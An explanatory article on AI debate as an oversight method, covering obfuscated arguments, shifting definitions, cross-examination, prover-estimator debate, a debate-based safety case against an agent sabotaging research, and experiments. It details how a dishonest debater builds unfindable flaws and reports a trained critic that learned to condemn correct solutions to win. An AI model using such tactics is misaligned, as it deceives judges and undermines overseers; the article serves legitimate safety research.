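The name can mislead. In everyday English, "obfuscated" fits any argument that someone has made hard to follow, including one that equivocates. In Barnes's narrower sense, the two problems differ:

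| | Equivocation | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the flaw? | It moves, depending on the reading | It stays in one place |
| Can the debaters find it? | Yes, once they know the reading | No |
| Do consistent answers reveal it? | Yes | No |
| Does cross-examination help? | Yes | Only by confirming what each claim means |

Barnes told Filan that she thought changes to the rules had fixed ambiguity, but that obfuscated arguments would need a completely different approach.

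### The factoring example

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem by asking whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. It is the product of two large primes, which nobody has published.

A computer can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2<sup>n−1</sup> by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2<sup>90</sup> by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but this test does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller-Rabin test, a stronger version of this test, is fast even for a number as large as RSA-2048. Both debaters can therefore be sure that RSA-2048 has factors.

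The dishonest debater argues that it has none, on the basis of two sub-claims:

- There is no prime factor below X.
- There is no prime factor above X.

The debater picks X so that the two sub-claims seem equally likely to be true. Neither sub-claim is ambiguous, and ten copies of the debater would all explain them the same way.

Taken literally, this version is too easy for the honest debater. A product of two different primes has one prime below its square root and one above, so the first sub-claim must be false if X is above the square root, and the second must be false if X is below it. The task becomes hard again if the sub-claims cover only possible factors up to the square root. That range is enough because every number that is not prime has a prime factor in it. For 91, whose square root is about 9.5, the dishonest debater might claim that there is no factor from 2 to 5, which is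 true, and none from 6 to 9, which is false because 7 is a factor.

With RSA-2048, exactly one of the two restricted sub-claims is false, and finding out which one amounts to factoring the number. Someone who could always tell which range held the factor could keep halving that range and would find the factor after about 1,024 rounds. A dispute about the number of primes below a million also proceeds by halving, but the honest debater can count the primes in each half and see which figure is wrong.

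Factoring has advanced since Barnes and Christiano wrote. The record then was RSA-250, which has 829 binary digits, or bits. Factoring it would have taken a single computer core 2,700 years, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of an 896-bit number, which Weis found on September 19, 2026 with Anthropic's AI model Claude. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that this was the second record in 16 days. RSA-2048 is still out of reach. Despite rumours that AI had broken it, no government, company or research team had announced this by December 5, according to *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎？* (路老闆, 2026). If someone did factor it, the example would work just as well with a larger number, unless their method was fast for numbers of every size.

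Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular argument to defeat debate in practice. The honest debater can support the true answer with a proof that the primality test works. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof must contain an error, which sounds like the honest debater's complaint about the two ranges. But the proof is fairly short, and the honest debater may be able to convince the judge that an error in it would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. If the dishonest debater can't point to an error, there probably isn't one. A reader of the post asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the proof, which seems a fair question for a proof this short. Barnes and Christiano worry more about long arguments, and note that people have believed some incorrect mathematical proofs for years.

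### One false leaf claim in four

A second example, from formal logic, shows how a debater can spread the doubt evenly over an argument. The statement "A ⇒ F" means "if A, then F", and it is false only when A is true and F is false.

The dishonest debater wants to defend F, which both debaters know is false. The debater picks three unrelated statements, A, B and C, each of which has a 50% chance of being true as far as either side can tell, and builds this tree:

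- Sub-claim 1: A
  - Leaf claim 1.1: B ⇒ A
  - Leaf claim 1.2: (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- Sub-claim 2: A ⇒ F
  - Leaf claim 2.1: C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
  - Leaf claim 2.2: (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

The form is valid throughout, since each pair of claims implies the one above it. But because F is false, exactly one of the two sub-claims is false. If A is true, it is "A ⇒ F". If A is false, it is A itself. The false sub-claim in turn has exactly one false leaf claim below it:

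| Is A true? | Deciding statement | The only false leaf claim |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | C is true | 2.1 |
| Yes | C is false | 2.2 |
| No | B is true | 1.1 |
| No | B is false | 1.2 |

Each row has a probability of one quarter, so the honest debater has no reason to attack one leaf claim rather than another.

The construction supports A with "B ⇒ A" instead of the simpler B because "B ⇒ A" is always true when A is true. It therefore never puts a false claim under a true one, and only one path through the tree consists entirely of false claims. If B alone were used, a true sub-claim A could rest on a false leaf claim B, and the honest debater would have an extra flaw to find.

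The debater can extend the tree with new 50% statements indefinitely. After ten levels, it has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 leaf claims, of which one is false. An honest debater who has to guess at every fork has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one.

Cross-examination doesn't improve these odds. If the honest debater asks what A means and whether it is true, every copy can give the same definition and say yes, as the argument requires. The honest debater then knows exactly what the opponent is committed to, but still doesn't know whether it is false.

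Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for making these arguments in ordinary language. The debater looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The sub-claim has to be substantial enough to support the answer, and should sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and repeats the process to defend each of those two claims. After enough repetitions, either the debater is defending something true, or they have collected so many false assumptions that they can support almost anything.

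The team wrote arguments of this kind about the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and thought they could do the same for every physics question they had studied. But the evidence is thin. Barnes told Filan that the team had judged the arguments by eye and had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works.

### Why honest and dishonest arguments look alike

A judge can't reject an argument just because it is long and depends on every step being right, since honest arguments can have the same structure. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees for the honest answers to some of their physics questions, and these contained about 30 claims with less than half of each tree filled in. The judge also can't demand that debaters give their real reasons, because an expert may reach an answer through intuition and shortcuts, and then have to build a much longer argument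 for someone who lacks them.

A dishonest debater can attack a sound argument by saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere. To the judge, this looks the same as an honest debater objecting to a false argument without being able to find the flaw. In both cases, one debater defends a long argument and the other says it is wrong but can't identify the faulty step.

Checking a few steps hardly helps, because nearly every step of the dishonest argument is correct, as is every step of the honest one. If one of 1,024 leaf claims is false, a judge who checks 100 of them at random has less than a 10% chance of finding it. For a 90% chance, the judge would have to check 922.

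When the debaters have to give probabilities, the judge must choose between a dishonest debater who says a leaf claim is certainly true and an honest one who says it is 99.9% likely. Even in the honest physics trees, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

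The NEXP proof avoids this problem because its debaters have unlimited computing power, so unlike real models, they could factor RSA-2048 or search all 1,024 leaf claims.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time computations, the judge should trust only conclusions in a class called MA, short for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin, who may have unlimited computing power, gives Arthur a single written proof of polynomial length. Arthur checks it in polynomial time, can use random numbers, and must reach the right verdict with high probability. He can't ask Merlin any questions.

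This is a severe limit, because Arthur's method involves no debate. If an argument is short enough to meet the limit, a debater could write it out in full and a model trained to imitate a human judge could check every step. A reader proposed a version in which both debaters first write out their full arguments and then quote from each other's. Barnes replied that this would work and was close to how she imagined people would run debates in practice, but that it applied only to arguments short enough to write down.

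*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, explains why recursion saves no work when neither debater can locate the error. Suppose an AI system can solve a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which expands into 1,000 steps that a person could judge, so the full human-readable argument has a million steps. In a recursive debate, the first debater writes out its 1,000 steps, the opponent picks the one that is wrong, and the first debater expands only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. But if neither debater knows which of the first 1,000 steps is wrong, the opponent has to check all of them, which brings the total back to a million.

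Many useful answers may fall outside the limit. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident about far more questions than they could settle with an equally reliable step-by-step argument that a layperson could follow. A model may also trust a rule of thumb because the rule worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model could claim that it did well on each half of the training data and invite the opponent to challenge either claim. But as Barnes pointed out to Filan, neither debater is likely to remember how well the rule did on which data. The halves are well defined, like the two ranges of possible factors, but nobody in the debate can say which half contains the error.

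Long arguments remain trustworthy if it would take many errors to overturn them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives the example of a claim that is true if most published papers on a topic support it. If a debater says two thirds of the papers do when most do not, at least a quarter of the papers cited in support must be misrepresented. Checking a handful of those at random will probably expose the lie. If the debater says 50 out of 99 do, a single bad paper could reverse the result, and the opponent might have to check all 50. The paper's protocol therefore lets the opponent win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. Prover-estimator debate, another response to obfuscated arguments, relies on a similar condition.

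### Can debaters argue about whether an argument is suspicious?

One reader of the 2020 post suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was the kind in which nobody could find a flaw, instead of looking for the flaw itself.

Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step. Her concern was that an expert has to explain to the judge why an argument looks suspicious, and those reasons may be hard to defend in a debate. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will be cleaner, but can't turn that feeling into steps that a judge could check.

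She gave Filan an example of how much depends on the judge's knowledge. In a debate about mechanics, she might find it odd if a debater tracked all the forces, because an argument from energy is usually simpler. But in a debate about quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests giving the judge more concrete evidence by testing whether the opponent can answer the kind of question its argument depends on. Cross-examination normally tests what a debater meant, so this is a different use of it. In the factoring example, the honest debater secretly picks two primes and multiplies them, so it knows the product's factors. It then asks a fresh copy of the opponent whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy confidently says there is no such factor when there is one, the judge learns that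 the opponent makes such claims without being able to check them.

A reader objected that the copy could answer "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against the opponent only if the judge had reason to think the test question was about as hard as the original, and that nobody had found a useful way to make "about as hard" precise. The copy must also be unable to tell a test from a real question. For some problems, nobody can prepare a suitable test. For example, the post describes a cryptographic puzzle for which it is hard to produce even one instance together with its solution.

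### How the two problems could combine

Barnes and Christiano treat ambiguity and obfuscation separately, but a debater could presumably use both in one argument. The simplest way would be to fall back on obfuscation once the ambiguity is exposed. Suppose the dishonest debater in the iceberg debate says under cross-examination that "the iceberg" includes the air inside it. The honest debater then attacks the claim that the iceberg's displacement increases. The dishonest debater could support that claim with a long obfuscated argument in which every term keeps its meaning. Cross-examination would have led the honest debater to the right branch of the argument, but the search for the flaw would stall further down.

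This would probably fail in the iceberg example, because the honest debater has a short argument from the iceberg's weight that the judge could check. The combination is more dangerous when the honest debater's argument is also long.

A false argument could also depend on a shift in meaning that nobody can find. A debater might assemble a long argument from many sources that use a term such as "active user" in slightly different ways, without knowing which of the differences matters. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but not which two claims conflict. Cross-examination would expose the conflict if the questions concerned the right two claims. Otherwise, the honest debater would have to ask what the term means in one leaf claim after another. Two AI systems could get through 1,024 such questions without involving the judge, but they could not get through a tree with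 2<sup>100</sup> leaf claims.

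## Which other debate rules limit shifting definitions?

Cross-examination settles what a term means only when a debater asks about it. Other debate rules settle meanings earlier or for the whole argument. These rules range from adding a few characters of text to requiring a debater to write out every step of an argument.

### Three smaller rules from 2020

The 2020 rules of Barnes and colleagues let debaters number a piece of text and cite it by its number, as in "(3) implies (4)". Anyone can use the number to find the original words, and the judge can trust that they are exact. Numbering a claim fixes its wording and adds very little text, because a number is shorter than the claim it stands for.

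References to earlier statements protect against changes in wording. If a debater starts with "people who use the service every week" and later talks about "people with accounts in use", the opponent can keep citing the original phrase. But references don't help when the words stay the same and only the meaning changes. For example, "There are 2 primes between 5 and 10" could keep the same wording throughout a debate and still have four readings, depending on whether each endpoint is included.

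Under a second rule, a person called the "question-definer" tells the debaters what the original question means, and this person's answers count as correct. Barnes and Christiano added this role because they didn't want debates to be decided by how someone interpreted an ambiguous physics puzzle, when the ambiguity was mostly a side effect of their experimental setup. They expected some ambiguity to remain even with a long explanation of each puzzle.

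The question-definer knows about as much physics as the judge. They can read other puzzles from the same set to learn which simplifications are usual, but they see neither the debate nor the answer, so they can't favour whichever side is losing. The rule takes up another person's time and covers only the wording of the question. It would settle whether the tub in the iceberg puzzle starts out full, but not what a debater means by "the iceberg's displacement".

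Outside an experiment, the person who asked the question would have to define it. In a reply to a comment on the 2020 writeup, one of the researchers said they were fairly comfortable with letting a snapshot of a debater define the questions the debater wrote. They were less sure about the question that starts the debate, and didn't know whether its meaning should include things the asker doesn't know yet. For example, someone who asks how many active users a service has may not realise that the yearly and weekly counts differ, so they may not have meant either one.

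The third rule deals with arguments in which every claim is correct but the claims together suggest something false. Barnes and Christiano add a question to every round about which answer to the main question is better, given the answers in that round. They call this "meta-debate". The honest debater can make this question the subject of the next round and attack the step from the claims to the conclusion.

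Meta-debate doesn't hold any term to one meaning. Like any objection to an argument's structure, it works best once both definitions are on record, for example after cross-examination. It also adds a branch to every round, where the judge has to weigh several claims together instead of ruling on one.

Under the same rules, the judge decides which of two answers is better, not whether a claim is true. Barnes and Christiano give the example "The King of France is bald", which is hard to call true or false because France has no king. Comparing answers also makes it less useful for a debater to avoid committing to one. A debater who won't say whether one login a year makes someone an active user has to persuade the judge that leaving the question open is better than the opponent's definite answer.

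### Writing out the whole argument first

A stricter approach is to make a debater write the entire argument before the opponent challenges any of it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras presented at a machine learning conference in 2024, turns this into a formal protocol:

1. The first debater writes out every step of the argument.
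2. The second debater names one step that it says is wrong, along with the earlier steps it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those steps and checks the one in dispute.

The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. The honest debater needs only a little more computing time than going through the argument once, and still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

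The paper's motivating example is a legal contract drafted by a language model. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage matters. But paying experts to read every contract during training would be far too expensive. With this protocol, experts would read only the disputed passage and whatever it depends on.

In the active-users example, the dishonest debater might write:

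1. An active user is anyone who has logged in this year.
2. By that definition, there are 10 million active users.
3. By that definition, an active user spends $5 a month on average.
4. The service therefore takes in $50 million a month.

The honest debater names step 3. The judge reads it together with step 1, checks the payment records and finds that the average is $1. If the dishonest debater had used a different definition in step 3, the honest debater would name step 4 instead, and the judge would see that it multiplies figures for two different groups. Either way, the definitions are written down before the honest debater chooses what to attack, so the honest debater doesn't need to question a saved copy.

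This only works if the judge sees the earlier steps as well as the disputed one. A judge who read step 3 alone could accept the payment records of the weekly users. Each step in the formal model depends on only a small part of the argument, but a step in an ordinary document may rely on definitions scattered over many pages, so the judge has more to read.

Writing everything out also avoids obfuscated arguments, but only when the argument is short enough to write down. If each step took 50 words, a million steps would take 50 million words, or about 500 long novels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large software change in their paper on prover-estimator debate. The AI system that wrote the code would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

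*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves open what to do when a model can work out an answer but has no reasonably short argument that a person could check.

The written definitions can also be ambiguous. "Logged in" might or might not include an app that connects automatically when someone turns on their phone. The theorems assume that human judgment gives each query a definite answer, or a definite probability of "yes", so they don't cover a judge who counts automatic connections when checking the number of users but not when checking spending.

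### How prover-estimator debate works

Prover-estimator debate is an attempt to keep recursive debates short without letting obfuscated arguments win. One debater, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. In the July 2026 revision by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for each possible answer. A random draw then picks an answer using those probabilities, and the prover receives a small payment if it matches their own.
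2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the claim under discussion is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A random draw makes each sub-claim true or false according to those probabilities, which determines whether the main claim would hold. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
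5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

In most earlier forms of debate, the opponent had to find the false sub-claim. Here the prover chooses where the debate goes, and the estimator only has to judge reasonably where a mistake might be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review, where a reviewer who can't find a bug may still be able to tell which parts are likely to have bugs and ask for tests of them.

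The rewards depend on the size of the estimator's error because rewarding whoever is closer to the truth would encourage overconfidence, a problem Barnes and Christiano noticed in 2020. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, the dishonest debater would win 98% of the time under that rule.

### One hidden flaw among many sub-claims

Suppose the prover defends a false claim by splitting it into q sub-claims that all have to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. In ordinary recursive debate, the opponent has to guess and picks the false one with probability 1/q.

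The estimator can instead give every sub-claim a probability of 1 − 1/q, which is 90% when there are ten sub-claims. To gain anything, the prover has to pick a sub-claim and say whether 90% is too low or too high. If they say it is too low, they gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, so their average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying it is too high also gains them nothing on average. The prover knows there is a flaw, but this doesn't help them because the estimator's probabilities already account for it.

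Splitting the chosen sub-claim in the same way doesn't help the prover either. With ten more sub-claims, the estimator gives each one about a 1 in 100 chance of being false.

The estimator must also say how the sub-claims depend on one another. If ten sub-claims each had an independent 90% chance of being true, there would be a 35% chance that all ten were true. But the estimator has said that the main claim is certainly false, so the prover could gain by pointing out the inconsistency. The estimator avoids this by saying that exactly one of the ten is false. Barnes and Christiano (2020) dealt with a similar problem. If A and B can't both be true, they wanted the honest debater to be able to say that A has a 50% chance of being true, and that B has no chance if A is true.

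Keeping track of these dependencies takes a lot of computation. Ten sub-claims can be true or false in 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations. In the revised proof, the size of the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so the prover can split each claim into only a few parts.

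The revision also corrects an error in the first version by replacing conditional probabilities with marginal ones. A marginal probability is the chance that a sub-claim is true by itself, while a conditional probability takes into account the results already drawn for the earlier sub-claims.

Suppose exactly one of ten sub-claims is false, so each has a 90% marginal probability of being true. If the random draw marks the first nine as true, the conditional probability that the tenth is true is zero. But the draw doesn't change the facts, and the tenth is still true nine times out of ten. A prover could choose it, say that zero is too low, and usually collect a large reward without knowing where the flaw is.

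### Why the argument has to be stable

Giving slightly low probabilities to many sub-claims stops a dishonest prover, but it could also defeat an honest one. Suppose a true claim depends on twelve sub-claims, all true and all necessary. A dishonest estimator could say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. The estimator is completely wrong about the main claim, but off by only 1/12, or about 8 percentage points, on each sub-claim.

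The protocol therefore reliably rewards honest provers only when their arguments are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the sub-claims cause an error of at most ρε in the probability of the main claim. If all twelve sub-claims are necessary, ρ is 12.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with a claim that depends on what most studies found, for which ρ is 4. To see how a factor of 4 can arise, suppose eight of twelve studies support a treatment, so the claim "most studies support it" is true. The estimator's answers would make that claim false only if they were wrong about at least two of the eight. If the chance of being wrong about each study is at most ε, the expected number of mistakes among the eight is at most 8ε, so the chance of two or more is at most 4ε.

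To reach that limit, a dishonest estimator could sort the eight studies into four pairs and say that each pair has a 20% chance of containing no study that supports the treatment, and that this never happens in two pairs at once. These estimates give the main claim an 80% chance of being false, although the probability for each study is off by only 20 percentage points.

The payments grow by a factor of ρ each round to make up for this. Suppose the honest prover says that most studies support the treatment, and the estimator gives this a 20% chance. With one split into sub-claims, the three payments have weights of 1/16, 1/4 and 1. By lying at the start, the estimator saves 1/16 × 0.8 = 0.05 on the first payment. The prover says that 20% is too low, and the estimator then has two obvious options:

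| What the estimator says about the eight studies | Prover's gain when the sub-claims are combined | Prover's gain when the judge checks a study |
|---|---|---|
| The truth, that all eight support the treatment | 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.20 | 0 |
| An 80% chance for each, to match the earlier lie | 0 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 |

Either way, the estimator loses 0.20 to save 0.05. With more rounds, the estimator can put off the loss but not avoid it.

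### What the theorems guarantee

The first guarantee applies to an honest prover who can answer every sub-claim correctly and whose argument is stable. In a debate with d rounds of splitting, this prover gains at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> on average, however powerful the estimator is. With ρ = 4 and one split, this minimum is 1/16.

The second guarantee limits how much a dishonest prover can gain. For every prover, some estimator limits the prover's average gain to about 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. In the same example, a prover that answers 70% of questions correctly would gain at most about 70% of 1/16. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, though not vastly more when each claim has few sub-claims.

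Together, these results mean that if the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds as well as possible, the prover should answer almost every question correctly. The results are averages over many questions, so they don't guarantee the right verdict in any particular debate.

Only the first guarantee depends on stability, so an unstable argument may leave an honest prover without a reward, but it doesn't make lying rewarding. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe making arguments more stable by collecting several independent pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a vote. The protocol can't check that the evidence is independent, and if it isn't, this method could also make false claims look well supported.

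Stability also affects how many debates training needs. If an opponent has to guess which of twelve sub-claims is false in each of five rounds, it finds the flaw about once in 12<sup>5</sup> = 248,832 debates. For a prover-estimator debate with ρ = 4, the corresponding figure is 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024, ignoring constant factors.

The second guarantee doesn't show that training will find the right estimator. The proof constructs that estimator by repeatedly comparing its probabilities with the true answers, which nobody has for hard questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces a strong response to its current strategy.

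### A shifting definition defeats the estimator

At the end of a prover-estimator debate, the prover must supply the facts behind the last claim "with no other debate context". As in cross-examination, the prover can't adjust these facts to suit the path the debate took. If two branches depend on whether a certain customer logged in this year, the prover gives the same answer in both.

This fixes the facts at the bottom of the tree, but the mathematical model also assumes that each sub-claim has one correct answer before the debate begins. The claim "There are 10 million active users" has no single correct answer until someone defines "active user".

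In the active-users argument, no definition makes both sub-claims true, so the estimator might treat exactly one as false and assign each a 50% chance of being the false one.

This would work against a hidden flaw, because the prover would be guessing too. But a prover with an ambiguous term can always win by choosing either sub-claim, saying that 50% is too low, and then picking the definition that makes that sub-claim true. If the estimator instead gives both sub-claims a 100% chance, those estimates imply that the main claim is true. This conflicts with the estimator's earlier view that the main claim was false, and the prover gains from the conflict. No set of probabilities is safe, because the prover decides which sub-claim is true after seeing them.

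Asking an isolated copy of the prover would help only if the question were about the definition and, as in cross-examination, didn't reveal which sub-claim was in dispute. A combined protocol could include such questions before the estimator gives any probabilities, but the existing theorems don't cover it.

### What a safety case would require

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The developers want to be sure the agent won't sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results, so they train it through debate to be honest.

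The sketch requires a debate protocol in which both debaters are honest when they play as well as possible, and no dishonest answer would receive a higher reward. This must also hold for debaters with realistic limits on their computing power. Buhl and colleagues chose prover-estimator debate as their example because they believed it could meet both requirements despite obfuscated arguments.

One proposal uses an imaginary process called M, which would be impractical to run, to connect winning debates with telling the truth. M expands every argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge rule on every path. The developers would have to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and show that M's answers are mostly true and remain so after small changes.

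Shifting definitions undermine the second part. If M's judges see only leaf claims, they may miss the inconsistency, and a debate that copied M perfectly would have the same flaw. Buhl and colleagues list the problem among the objections that could defeat their safety case. They write that cross-examination avoids the problem but prover-estimator debate does not, and they hope future protocols can combine the two.

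As an extra check in the sketch, a version of the model debates each of the agent's research papers several times, on questions such as whether it contains untrue claims. The developers use a paper only if it passes every time. Buhl and colleagues warn that this might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading. A paper that switched between two definitions of "active user" could pass every time if the debates covered only whether its individual statements were true. In the sketch, the models also debate the agent's actions while it prepares the paper, which Buhl and colleagues expect to reduce the risk somewhat.

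### Definitions that a computer can check

Mathematics offers a more reliable way to keep definitions fixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. This would also help with stability, because one wrong step can ruin a mathematical proof, whereas a conclusion drawn from many studies can survive a few errors.

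In Lean, a debater can't leave the meaning of "between 5 and 10" open. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, has four names for such a range, depending on which ends it includes: Icc for both, Ioc for only the upper end, Ico for only the lower end and Ioo for neither. These match the four readings in the prime number debate. A debater who chose Icc for both ranges in that debate couldn't prove that adding the two counts gives the right total. The computer checks the whole proof, so it would catch a conflict between two branches that a judge might never see together.

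The debaters have to write their definitions and proofs in full, and someone has to check that the formal statement matches the original question. The two can differ even when careful researchers write them. The Lean version of a theorem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* uses different constants from the printed version, and the paper advises readers to trust the Lean constants if in doubt.

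Lean could also check part of the active-users argument. If the debaters defined active users as a precise set of accounts, Lean could check that the count and the average spending referred to the same set, and that the multiplication was correct. It couldn't check whether the company's records were accurate, or whether the person who asked the question would have called those accounts active.

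## What have experiments with people and language models shown?

Debates between people first showed that a dishonest debater can exploit ambiguity. In later experiments with language models, a critic often helped a weaker judge with mathematics, programming and puzzles. However, no published experiment seems to have measured how often AI debaters equivocate, or tested whether questioning saved copies of them prevents it.

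### OpenAI's debates between people

Barnes and colleagues began in 2019 with debates that had almost no structure. Two people took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then read the transcript and picked an answer. The researchers planned to compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the correct or an incorrect answer.

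The team soon gave this up. Workers tried to finish as fast as possible, and the team still worried about data quality after screening for able ones. Using better judges who could talk to the debaters did not solve the problem either. Debates still did not work reliably when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them, so careless judging was not the main cause.

A dishonest debater could get away with ignoring a question, calling it badly specified, or repeating the most compelling part of their case in new words, and judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. They could also break the problem down in a misleading way and then make claims that were individually true. An honest debater who only attacked this breakdown seemed to do worse than one who could present their own argument. The later rules therefore had both sides present their arguments at the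 same time and then attack each other's.

Recursion stopped a debater from wandering off, but it made the ambiguity problem much more visible, as in the iceberg debate.

The team chose puzzles from *Thinking Physics* after trying other tasks, including reading questions where the judge saw only quotations from the text. They wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, with one correct answer and no short, decisive argument for it. A question about slinkies did not meet these criteria. Videos clearly show how a slinky behaves, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation.

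Barnes and colleagues replaced the statistical comparisons with a target of more than 90% correct answers within ten minutes. They wanted honesty to have an advantage large enough to see without statistics, and checking for that was quicker. They tested new rules mostly within the team because the rules still had many failures that were easy to find.

This way of working explains why there are no good figures on cross-examination. Barnes and colleagues write in their overview that it "also seems to help in practice", but they don't report how accurate judges were with and without it. They couldn't copy their human debaters, so they used substitutes.

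Barnes and Christiano continued the human debates in 2020. They list ambiguity among the problems they encountered and cross-examination as the solution, but again give no success rate. They also found a new way for a dishonest debater to stall. If chance decided which debater chose the next sub-claim, the dishonest one could keep returning to the same question, and the debate might never reach a claim that the judge could understand. They responded by deducting a small part of a debater's score for choosing.

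The OpenAI debates are good evidence that the ambiguity problem exists, because it appeared on puzzles that the debaters understood well and the researchers could follow closely. They are much weaker evidence that cross-examination solves the problem.

### Early experiments with language models

Much of the early work used QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the judge in these experiments saw only short, verified quotations that the debaters chose. Kenton and colleagues summarise the results. In 2022, debates of one or two turns between people did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got good results from language models when the judge couldn't see the passage, while an earlier study led by Kenton had mixed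 results on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that some of the gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, not from the judge checking arguments better. These experiments provide little evidence about shifting definitions because the judges read the exchange as a whole instead of ruling on a leaf claim, and because verifying a quotation confirms its wording but not the debater's interpretation of it.

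### The critic that reversed itself

In July 2026, researchers reported training debaters by reinforcement learning. A Qwen3 model both proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems and critiqued them. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each solution was valid. The shorter version of the debate ended with the critique. In the longer version, the proposer replied and the critic then gave a final response.

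The researchers compared both versions of debate with training on the known answers, which they expected to work best, and with training a proposer that faced no critic, which they expected to work worst. Under the weak judge, both versions of debate performed between the two. Each method was run only once, and all four gave similar results when the Qwen3 model was the judge. Kenton and colleagues add that the model had nearly mastered these problems before training, and that its trainers limited how much it could write while reasoning.

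The proposer's solutions improved, but after the first 50 steps of training in the longer debate, the weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. The critic would first write that the proposal "appears correct" and then, in its final turn, call it "INCORRECT", which the researchers call a back-stab strategy. They blame the rules, which rewarded the critic only for getting solutions rejected and let nobody answer its last statement.

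The critic changed its position rather than equivocating. It used "correct" with the same meaning in both turns and openly contradicted itself. An equivocating critic would have kept the word and changed its meaning, for example by explaining later that "correct" had referred only to the arithmetic, not the proof. Changing position can be honest, since a critic that finds an error on a second reading should say so, but this critic attacked solutions whether or not they contained an error.

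Cross-examination would have revealed little more about the contradiction, because both statements were already in the transcript. A copy saved after the first critique would presumably have repeated that the proposal appeared correct, but the judge had already read that and still ruled for the critic.

The proposer might have done better by questioning copies of the critic saved after the final statement. It could have asked ten copies which step was wrong. If the critic had no real error in mind, the copies would probably have named different steps. If they had all named the same step, the proposer could have defended it. But the proposer would have needed another turn to use the answers, and the judge would have had to give more weight to inconsistency than to emphatic language. The researchers suggest simpler changes, either imposing a large penalty when the proposer can show that a critique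 is spurious or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

### Selecting the most persuasive of many answers

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, used best-of-N in place of reinforcement learning. A model writes N answers, and the experimenters keep the one the judge scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever persuades the judge.

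The 28 questions covered programming, puzzles with coloured grids, and mathematical proofs in Lean. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That came to about 52,500 pieces of text and cost roughly $500. The main judge was a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B.

On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more persuasive but less often correct. Adding a critic prevented this. Using the most persuasive of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference. A rebuttal round raised accuracy on programming and grid puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs.

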